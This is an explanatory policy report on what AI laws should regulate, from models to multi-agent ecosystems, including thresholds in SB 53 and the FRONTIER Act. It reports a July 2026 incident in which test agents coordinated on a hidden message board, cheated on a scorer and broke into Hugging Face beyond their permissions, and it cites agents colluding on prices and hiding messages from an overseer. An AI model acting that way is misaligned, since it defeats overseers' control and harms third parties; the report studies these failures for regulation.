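# Choosing what AI law regulates: model, application, platform or agent ecosystem

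## What a regulated unit is, and the layers of an agent system

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) differ in what they apply to. Some apply to an AI model, meaning the trained network and its numerical weights. Others apply to the company that trained the model, or to an AI system, also called an application, which combines a model with the software that lets people use it. A law's regulated unit is the thing whose existence, release or use triggers a legal duty. The spread of agents has made this unit harder to choose. Agents are AI systems that plan and act through software tools with little step-by-step human direction, and their behavior depends on parts that several companies own and on the other agents they interact with.

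Legislators are passing AI laws before the question of what to regulate is settled. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The press calls all of them "AI legislation", whether they deal with deepfakes, biased decisions or rogue systems.

### The four parts of a rule

The drafter of a rule must choose the unit, the trigger, the duty-holder and the moment. The trigger is the property that brings a unit under the rule, such as its size, use, number of users or sector. The duty-holder is the person or company that must comply, and the moment is when the duty applies. Suppose a rule requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to test it for bias before the first sale. The unit is the application, the trigger is its use in hiring, the duty-holder is the seller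 and the moment is the first sale. If the drafter changes "before the first sale" to "every year", the rule also covers products already on the market.

Drafters and commentators easily confuse the unit with the duty-holder. Only people and organizations can owe legal duties, so an AI law can look like a law "on developers" whatever its unit. For example, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, placed duties on developers, but its unit was a model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a developer could let a foreign government steal an algorithmic secret, or fail to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems, without breaking any rule about how it handles its models.

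They propose regulating the firm itself, for instance any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The regulated unit is then also the duty-holder. They also describe a halfway design, in which training one sufficiently large model brings the whole firm under the law, with duties that cover all its risky activities. The same company might do the paperwork under all three designs, but the scope of the law would differ considerably.

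An Italian case shows how confusion between a model and the service built on it can go unnoticed. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly over personal data that OpenAI had used in training. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, observe that the order applied to the service, although the disputed data had already shaped the model's weights. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and tools for users' rights, and did not say publicly whether it had removed the data. Because OpenAI owned both the model and the service, nobody had to decide which was at issue. If another company had run the service on OpenAI's model, the order would have applied to a company with no control over the weights.

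### One purchase, seven layers

Suppose a man asks his personal agent to buy a kettle for under €60 that will arrive by Friday. He uses one company's app, which runs on another company's model. The app has an orchestration layer, which is software that assigns tasks to agents, passes messages between them and grants permissions. It gives the search to one agent and the payment to another. The search agent finds a shop whose sales agent runs on a platform that hosts agents for many sellers.

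The buyer's agent and the shop's agent communicate through A2A, a message standard that Google transferred to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Each agent has a card that lists its abilities and how to reach it, and each job has an identifier and a status. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, meaning that its model, tools, memory and plan stay hidden.

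Payment then follows a fixed order in the checkout that *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes. The agent opens a session with the shop, and the shop returns the authoritative cart, with the amount, the currency and the payment methods it accepts. The agent requests a payment allowance only after the buyer approves. The allowance is valid only for that session and shop, up to a maximum sum and until an expiry date. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed records called mandates, one for the buyer's intent and one for the cart. Under AP2's *core concepts*, a separate credentials provider, such as a digital wallet, manages the card details. AP2 is also designed so that each party sees only the data its role requires.

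These signatures are strong evidence of which cart the parties signed, but not that the cart matched the person's request, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out. If the agent has picked a stovetop kettle for a man who wanted an electric one, the signatures will still be valid. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns of a similar weakness on the shop's side, where a message can be valid in form while the commercial facts behind it, such as the stock level, are false or out of date.

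| Layer | Who controls it | What the controller can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whoever holds the weights and runs them | Requests and answers that pass through that copy |
| Developer | The firm's own management | Training data, test results, security and its other models |
| System (the buyer's app) | The app's maker | The man's request, the tools the agent called, the final cart |
| Orchestration layer | Often the app's maker, sometimes a software supplier or the user | Which agent received which task and which permissions |
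| Platform | Its operator | Which agents it hosts, and the traffic on its own servers |
| Protocol | A standards body, which writes the specification | The specification, but not the purchases |
| Ecosystem | Nobody | Nobody sees all of it |

The rows are roles, and one company may fill several. In Curl and Rozenshtein's example, Google rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and runs the Gemini app. Under AP2, one entity may likewise play more than one of the five roles. A rule addressed to "the developer" or "the platform" therefore has to specify a function, because a company's name doesn't show which of its roles the rule covers.

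Shared ownership also changes who can see a transaction. If one developer hosts the model behind both the buyer's agent and the shop's, its logs could hold both sides of the negotiation, though neither the man nor the shop would know. Usually no one can see both sides. Curl and Rozenshtein note that ordinary online marketplaces often cannot tell whether a transaction involves AI. The groups that maintain the protocols do not run the transactions that use them. Working groups at FIDO, an industry alliance for authentication standards, are to continue standardizing AP2. They can change the next version of the specification, but they take no part in the kettle order and could not stop it.

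### Where a model ends and a system begins

The table lists the model and the system separately, as some laws do, but the line between them is not settled. The European Union's AI Act sets one group of duties for suppliers of general-purpose AI models and another for suppliers of AI systems. The Act uses the term "AI model" to define general-purpose AI models but never defines the term itself. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* highlights this gap in its conference abstract.

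Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They screened 896 papers and kept 37, all in English. They also manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, mainly from the EU, the United States and China. Across these papers and documents, they found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model". Many of these definitions copy one another, so even the smaller count overstates how many were developed independently.

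Most of the official definitions derive from the OECD's, which drew on a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the OECD's 2019 text, "model" meant a representation of the system's surroundings, such as a machine would need to predict that food goes bad in a closed fridge. By 2024, it meant a core component that turns inputs into outputs. The later meaning suits a chatbot much better, but the OECD's 2024 document still contains both.

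Sun and colleagues propose defining a model narrowly, as trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. A component of the system counts as part of the model if it is made of trained parameters. The weights are therefore part of the model, but a system prompt (the standing instruction that an app's maker gives the model) and a database that the app searches for answers are not.

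A firm that fine-tunes a model trains it further on its own examples, often using an adapter, a small set of new parameters added to an unchanged base. Sun and colleagues count the adapter as part of the model because it consists of trained parameters and is useless alone. By that definition, the firm has changed the model, while a competitor that gets the same behavior from a longer system prompt has changed only a system. This distinction is clear, if slightly odd, and it fits at least one real dispute. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built on another company's model and blamed its inherent abilities, but the court focused on their system prompts and safety settings.

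The definition does not establish when a changed model becomes a new one. European Commission guidance uses a third of the original training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) as a marker. Sun and colleagues object that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, while a much larger update may change less. They also discuss a rival scheme that sorts changes by how substantial they are and counts jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards) as substantial. Under their own test, a jailbreak that works through a prompt does not modify the model.

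A model that its maker ships with a web browser and a payment function is harder to classify. Neither tool consists of trained parameters, so the package is a system that contains a model, whatever its maker calls it. Developers have used the labels "model" and "system" inconsistently. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, and Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that belong to the product. Sun and colleagues argue that bundling should not affect anyone's status, so a company that supplies a package with a model in it still owes a model provider's duties. Under that rule, a company could not avoid those duties by adding tools to its model.

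But a safety filter may itself be a trained network, and under their test such a filter is part of the model only "in some cases". They also leave open whether an agent's tools belong to its system. This matters a good deal in the kettle purchase, where the buyer's agent calls the shop's checkout as a tool. The checkout might count as part of the buyer's system if tools are included, but if they are excluded, the system assessed under the law cannot pay for anything.

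A drafter could reasonably adopt the definition to sort components. It is a poor basis for deciding what to test, because the abilities and risks of powerful systems increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, as Ball and Ramakrishnan stress.

### General-purpose models, and where in the chain to act

Whether AI has one task or many also affects the choice of unit. A task-specific system, such as one that scores loan applications, learns a single task from examples with known answers. A general-purpose model learns patterns from huge amounts of text or images for no particular task, and other companies then adapt it to theirs. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that this makes the general-purpose model a poor target for regulation. Lending, hiring and tenant screening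 raise much the same concerns about fairness and due process, so one rule can cover them all, and an examiner can check each system against known outcomes. The uses of a general-purpose model, such as writing children's stories, drafting contracts and debugging code, don't raise the same concerns as each other. They share only technical features, such as the model's size or training compute, which are weak evidence of any particular harm.

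Some bills mix up the two kinds. New Mexico's HB 60 calls for disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit score but very little sense for a chatbot. Wang and colleagues want regulators to target uses and consequences. They would allow technical thresholds only where a technology-neutral rule is impractical, the risk is severe and plausibly due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

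Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that technical properties are bad proxies, but they draw a different conclusion. They argue that rules on use cover too much. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment for the site's algorithm. Such rules also come too late for some dangers, because a bank or a shop can't easily detect a tendency to deceive that a model picked up in training. Both sides are right about the risks they have in mind. A regulator can judge loan software best where a bank uses it, but a model's tendency to deceive is present before any bank buys it.

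The same trade-off runs along the supply chain, which Curl and Rozenshtein divide into seven stages from chip makers to end users. Early in the chain, a few actors have great leverage. ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories use, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier of AI. A duty at this end can reach everything downstream before any harm occurs, but it is hard to tailor to particular uses, since a chip maker cannot separate medical research from weapons work. Late in the chain, the regulator knows the use and can, for example, set a maximum error rate for a diagnostic tool and check it against real results, but must also monitor a vast number of companies and users, some of them anonymous or abroad. Curl and Rozenshtein borrow the tort law principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent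 the harm most cheaply, and they concede that people will disagree about who that is. For the wrong kettle, the candidates include the model's developer, the app's maker, the shop, and the man who approved the cart.

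## Harms that arise between agents

The wrong kettle was one agent's mistake, and the agent's maker could have found the fault by testing it on more shopping requests. An agent-to-agent harm arises from how agents interact, so testing each agent alone may not reveal it. Before choosing which unit to regulate, a drafter should decide which of these harms the rule must catch.

Two models that each score well on safety tests can still be unsafe together. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes an experiment in which researchers paired two language models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. The models produced vulnerable software in under 3% of cases when working separately, but in 43% when working together. Nugteren attributes the failure solely to interaction. The original paper, by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, is titled *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations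 of Safe Models*, so it concerns a person who combines models on purpose. The experiment doesn't show how often two agents would cause such harm unprompted.

### Five mechanisms

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. The paper also lists seven risk factors, including network effects and feedback loops, that can lead to any of these failures. Two mechanisms among those factors, cascades and instructions that spread from agent to agent, deserve separate places in a drafter's list because they can do harm whatever the agents' goals are.

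| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example from online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Failed coordination | Agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together | A buyer's search agent and payment agent each wait for the other, and the offer expires |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals miss a result that would be better for some and worse for none | Buyers' agents reserve a kettle at every shop, so all the shops appear to be sold out |
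| Collusion | Agents cooperate at someone else's expense | Shops' pricing agents all keep the kettle at €60 |
| Spreading instruction | An agent passes on a harmful instruction, and the recipients pass it on again | A shop's agent tells buyers' agents to reveal home addresses and to repeat the message to others |
| Cascade | Agents react to each other's reactions until a small change becomes a large one | Two pricing agents push the kettle to €6,000 |

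### Failed coordination and conflict

Hammond and colleagues tested whether AI models could coordinate to let an emergency vehicle through simulated traffic. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A separate model described each scene to both copies. The specialized copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the extra training failed in two. Each specialized copy followed its own country's rules, so both could have passed if tested separately.

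The researchers chose rules that were bound to clash, and the models are now old, so the 78% failure rate is not an estimate of how often agents would fail in real traffic. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when agents have no time to communicate.

Conflict between agents may get worse as they become more capable, because they can pursue their users' interests more effectively. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on GovSim, a benchmark in which language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they take too much together. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Newer models might do better, but they would still have an incentive to take too much.

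Hammond and colleagues also imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. The assistant would pass a test of whether it serves its user, but it harms the restaurants and other diners.

### Collusion and cascades

German petrol stations provide evidence of collusion in a real market. Many adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017 onward. Assad and colleagues (2020), as summarized by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The evidence is indirect because it consists of prices, not a record of an agreement. But pricing software can learn that high prices are profitable without anyone intending it to collude.

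Agents built on language models can also talk to each other, which can help them collude. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a metal market with five sellers and five buyers over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so any price in between benefited both, but sellers gained most when it stayed near $100. The sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other. Groups of sellers built on different models were not always less prone to collusion than groups built on the same model, so a rule that only required a variety of models would not reliably prevent it.

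A platform could read the sellers' messages but might not catch everything. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

Language-model sellers can push prices down as well as up. In the simulated markets of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), they undercut one another until they were selling below unit cost. This doesn't contradict the simulation in which sellers raised prices, because the two used different market rules. A regulator that watched only for high prices would miss this downward spiral. *Agent Bazaar* also covers fraud in which one party poses as many sellers, and it trains agents to prevent both the spiral and the fraud.

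*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market where some agents shop for consumers and others sell for businesses. The leading models could approach the best possible result for the participants, but only under ideal search conditions. Changing a platform's search function could therefore change the outcome even if the agents stayed the same.

Even simple software can cause a cascade. In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. This can happen if one bot always charges 1% less than its rival and the rival always charges 25% more than the first bot. Each round then multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds. Either bot would set a sensible price against a competitor whose price was fixed. The textbook's price did no harm, but similar feedback between trading programs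 contributed to the 2010 flash crash in American financial markets.

It is hard to say which of the two bots was at fault, and assigning fault is harder in larger systems. Nugteren cites tests by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which the best AI methods identified the agent that caused a failure 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts spent more than 30 hours labeling the logs and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain. They had full access to the logs, whereas the companies behind a purchase like the kettle order would each have only their own. If a rule applies only after harm occurs and depends on identifying the agent responsible, regulators may not be able to find one.

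### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test coordinated with each other and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an unauthorized attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company did not intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but had meant to keep the agents isolated.

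Earlier signs of trouble appeared in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other on a shared internal service. In late June, agents took control of that service. On-call staff found the test and the agents' messages after a security alert on June 27, but advised that the run did not need to stop. The service failed on July 4, and OpenAI took it offline and added restrictions. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, while the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how much the agents were communicating.

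The agents set up a new message board on July 8. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there by July 13, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

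Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they used the board to look for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says they had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. METR judged that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the milestones the group reached.

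The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on July 11. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the public site and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents reached only five customer datasets and no other customer content. These datasets appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

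In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also entered four accounts on four other services, two of which they only read. On July 19, agents built on a different internal model regained administrator access to the shared service inside OpenAI, using material the earlier agents had left behind. Harm can therefore pass from one agent to another through a shared environment, even if the agents never exchange a message.

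Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on July 20. It announced its role the next day and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". Both companies concluded that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions, but METR read the agents' messages and reasoning and found that they had done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

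OpenAI's technical report attributes the event to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also reports that, in one test, the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI designed that test after the event, when it already knew which behavior to look for.

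Outside experts disagreed about whether to call the agent "rogue", according to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejected the word because the agent was cheating at the task it had received. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organization Apollo Research, accepted the word because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the test was poorly isolated and monitored.

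They commented on July 22, before OpenAI revealed how many agents had worked together. Schneier later compared the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under American computer crime law. One of METR's investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

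METR's figures are approximate. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period under review and could remove non-public information from the report. The team relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and the agents were often unreliable.

In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the incident was mainly collusion, because the agents cooperated when nobody wanted them to. Tests of a single model could have revealed part of the problem. OpenAI found afterwards that cheating had increased during the training that led to the main model. But single-model tests would not have shown what hundreds of agents could do with a message board. OpenAI controlled the models, the tests and the internal network, yet it missed the significance of the messages for weeks. On an open platform, records of such messages would be spread across many companies.

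### How far an instruction spreads

The incident also provides a rare measurement of how readily agents adopt ideas from other agents. Of the 533 agents METR examined, all of which had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. These agents had much in common, including their test and their developer, and they belonged to the small minority of OpenAI's tens of thousands of launched agents that had chosen to use the board. Unrelated agents on a public platform would probably accept far fewer instructions from each other, but a much lower rate can still be dangerous.

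Suppose every compromised agent sends a harmful instruction to 20 random others, and each recipient has a 4% chance of accepting it. Each case then causes 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 new ones on average, those cause 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. The spread dies out after about five cases on average, counting the first, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

If the chance of accepting is 6%, each case causes 1.2 new ones, and the instruction can keep spreading until many of the messages go to agents that have already accepted it. Let *z* be the share of the population that a large outbreak reaches. An average agent then receives 20*z* copies of the instruction, each with a 6% chance of success. Its chance of accepting at least one is about 1 − e^(−1.2*z*), which must equal *z*. The solution is about 0.31, so a large outbreak in a population of 100,000 agents would reach about 31,000.

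Even at 6%, about two thirds of outbreaks that begin with one agent die out early because the first few recipients happen to refuse. But an attacker who makes ten separate attempts has about a 98% chance that at least one spreads widely.

The two agents in this example would score 96% and 94% on a test of resistance to harmful instructions. An attack is contained in a population of the first agent but may spread through a population of the second. A buyer might still treat the two scores as equal, and a tester would need roughly 1,900 attempts on each agent to tell them apart reliably.

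The tipping point also depends on how many others each agent contacts. If the platform let each agent contact 30 others, the agent with the better score would also produce 1.2 new cases. If the platform allowed only 16, the weaker agent would produce 0.96, and the spread would die out. The agent's developer may not control that limit.

The calculation assumes that each message has an independent 6% chance of being accepted. Suppose instead that 6% of agents always accept the instruction and the rest never do. The first agent to accept it still leads 1.2 others to accept it, on average, but a large outbreak now reaches 31% of the vulnerable agents, or only about 2% of all agents. A test that sent one message to each agent would give 6% in both situations, so a tester has to repeat the attempt on the same agents to find out which one applies.

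The model also assumes a well-mixed population, in which any agent is equally likely to contact any other. Real networks usually have hubs. Suppose that a tenth of the agents have 110 contacts each and the rest have 10, so the average is still 20. If the busy agents also receive proportionately more messages, the instruction reaches them early, and a typical newly compromised agent has 65 contacts. An acceptance rate of 4% then produces 2.6 new cases instead of 0.8. Separate groups with few links between them limit the spread, since an outbreak may never leave the group where it started. A message board like the one in July doesn't fit the model, because a single post can reach everyone who reads the board.

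The acceptance rate will not stay constant either. Agents can reword an instruction to make it more persuasive, and in July some pressed others to join risky experiments. Operators can lower the rate by warning users, removing compromised agents or retraining the model. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that new training will teach models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. This might have helped in July, when the agents were using an unapproved channel, but it may help less on a platform built for agents to talk to each other, where a harmful instruction can arrive through the approved channel.

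## Model and developer thresholds in United States law

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state judged that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law, SB 53, is narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws to SB 53, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules.

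### A model test and a company test

All four measures apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A second, financial test determines which of these developers owe heavier duties. A company that has not trained such a model is not covered, however rich it is.

| Measure | Company test for heavier duties | What triggers the developer's duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
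| California, SB 53 | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model; a critical safety incident, reportable within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Over $500 million in annual revenue | The same events, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A revenue test | The same events, with 72 hours to report; large developers also need independent audits | Enacted in 2026 |
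| Congress, FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | The same events, with 72 hours to report; yearly audits for large developers | Introduced in July 2026; not law |

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that used computing costs instead of revenue for its threshold. The amended act follows California's law much more closely. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three state laws as enacted, while LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the federal bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

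All of these measures place duties on developers. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, as the think tank CSIS notes in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Under the newer measures, every covered developer must publish a report on a frontier model's intended uses and restrictions when it releases the model. The FRONTIER Act would also require every report to include any assessment of catastrophic risk, while the state laws require this only of large developers. A large developer must also publish a framework that explains how it finds and reduces such risks, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally.

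*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which public bodies then check. California may soon ask more of companies. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and in November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards (Office of the Governor, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

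### What the FRONTIER Act would cover

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. A statement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), quotes co-sponsor Erin Houchin, who cited an AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment. The bill would cover parts of such an event, but its definitions fit a single powerful model much better than many interacting agents.

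The FRONTIER Act (2026) counts the operations in a model's original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) or other substantial modification. A developer that uses 0.8 × 10^26 operations on the first run and 0.3 × 10^26 on reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold. The Act counts each model separately, so five models of 0.5 × 10^26 operations each stay below the threshold, however closely their agents work together. Running a trained model doesn't count, so a million agents built on a smaller model add nothing to the total.

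It is unclear whether a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. The original training and the fine-tuning together exceed 10^26 operations, so the new version could be a frontier model and the firm a frontier developer. On another reading, the firm would have to perform more than 10^26 operations itself. The answer matters for small firms because the lowest tier has no financial threshold. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that an earlier draft, released in June, would have excluded developers with revenue of $50 million or less from every tier.

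The two upper tiers depend on the company's size, including its affiliates. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Very large developers would also need continuing assessments by a licensed verification body. The internal-use duty is valuable for agent-to-agent harm because the agents in July were running inside OpenAI and no customer was using them. However, neither tier covers a company that only hosts or connects agents, because it has not trained a frontier model.

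Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of several things:

- helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that isn't publicly available;
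- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" were not in the June draft, though the state laws had them. They are hard to apply to harms that spread. Suppose one malicious instruction passes through four million shopping agents, and each loses $300 of its user's money, for a total of $1.2 billion. A regulator could treat this as one incident, because one instruction started it, or as four million small thefts. The bill doesn't define "incident", so a court might have to decide.

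Collusion on prices more clearly falls outside the bill, because the harm builds up over months of ordinary sales and price-fixing is not on the list of conduct. Failed coordination and conflict between agents are not on the list either, so they count only if they lead to something that is. A cascade among trading agents faces a further obstacle, since the bill's definition of property excludes any loss in the value of equity. If agents caused a share-price crash like the flash crash of 2010, investors' paper losses would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

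The bill also excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This sensibly protects a developer whose model merely wrote the emails in somebody else's fraud. But another company's agent is also software. If agents built on ten developers' models drive a market into a spiral, each developer can argue that the spiral would have happened without its model. OpenAI would have had a much harder time making that argument in July, when its own models ran all the agents. To close this gap, a drafter could have regulators judge the contribution of the interacting agents together, and then decide separately what each company owes.

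The reporting rules are better suited to a case like July's. Under the state laws, a loss of control is reportable only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The federal bill lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident without requiring harm, but does not define the phrase. The bill would also let members of the public report incidents confidentially, so Hugging Face could have filed a report on July 16, when it knew that agents had broken in but not whose they were.

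OpenAI's own deadline is harder to determine. The 72 hours start when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on July 20, but as early as June 27 its staff had seen agents exchanging messages on a service the agents had taken over. If taking over that service was already a loss of control, the report would have been due before the attack began. The definition should specify whether unauthorized coordination inside a developer's systems counts.

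### Whether 10^26 still marks the frontier

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce could write a better one. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that the measure is appealing because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins and a regulator can check it afterwards. The drawback is that training compute is a proxy for a model's abilities, which are themselves only a proxy for risk.

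The first of those links weakened in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on training progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an Anthropic employee confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act's broad method of counting operations would therefore not put these models over the threshold.

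Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, infers that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did exceed the threshold. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the federal bill. But the bill requires release reports and a safety framework only for frontier models, so Anthropic's smaller models would be exempt. A platform could fill up with agents built on a model that recently led the field, even though the model's developer never had to publish an assessment of it.

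The bill tests a developer's models before its spending, so a developer that kept every model below the threshold would have no obligations under the bill, however much it spent. That would be true even of Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that money paid for serving customers, which the bill's spending test doesn't clearly include, but the company would still look large by any ordinary measure.

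Under the FRONTIER Act, an official at the Department of Commerce would review the act's thresholds at least every two years, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. The official could raise the thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise them, since it brings more ordinary companies over a fixed line. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them. If a new method triples efficiency, a developer can match a 10^26-operation model with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and after a second such gain with about 1.1 × 10^25.

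Legislators had foreseen this, and the version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 also covered any model expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The final version dropped that clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Bullock and colleagues point out that the dropped clause keeps the law from missing capable models that need little compute, while the cost minimum keeps it from covering cheap models that need a lot. The December disclosure suggests that capable models below the compute threshold, which the final version no longer covered, arrived before cheap models above it.

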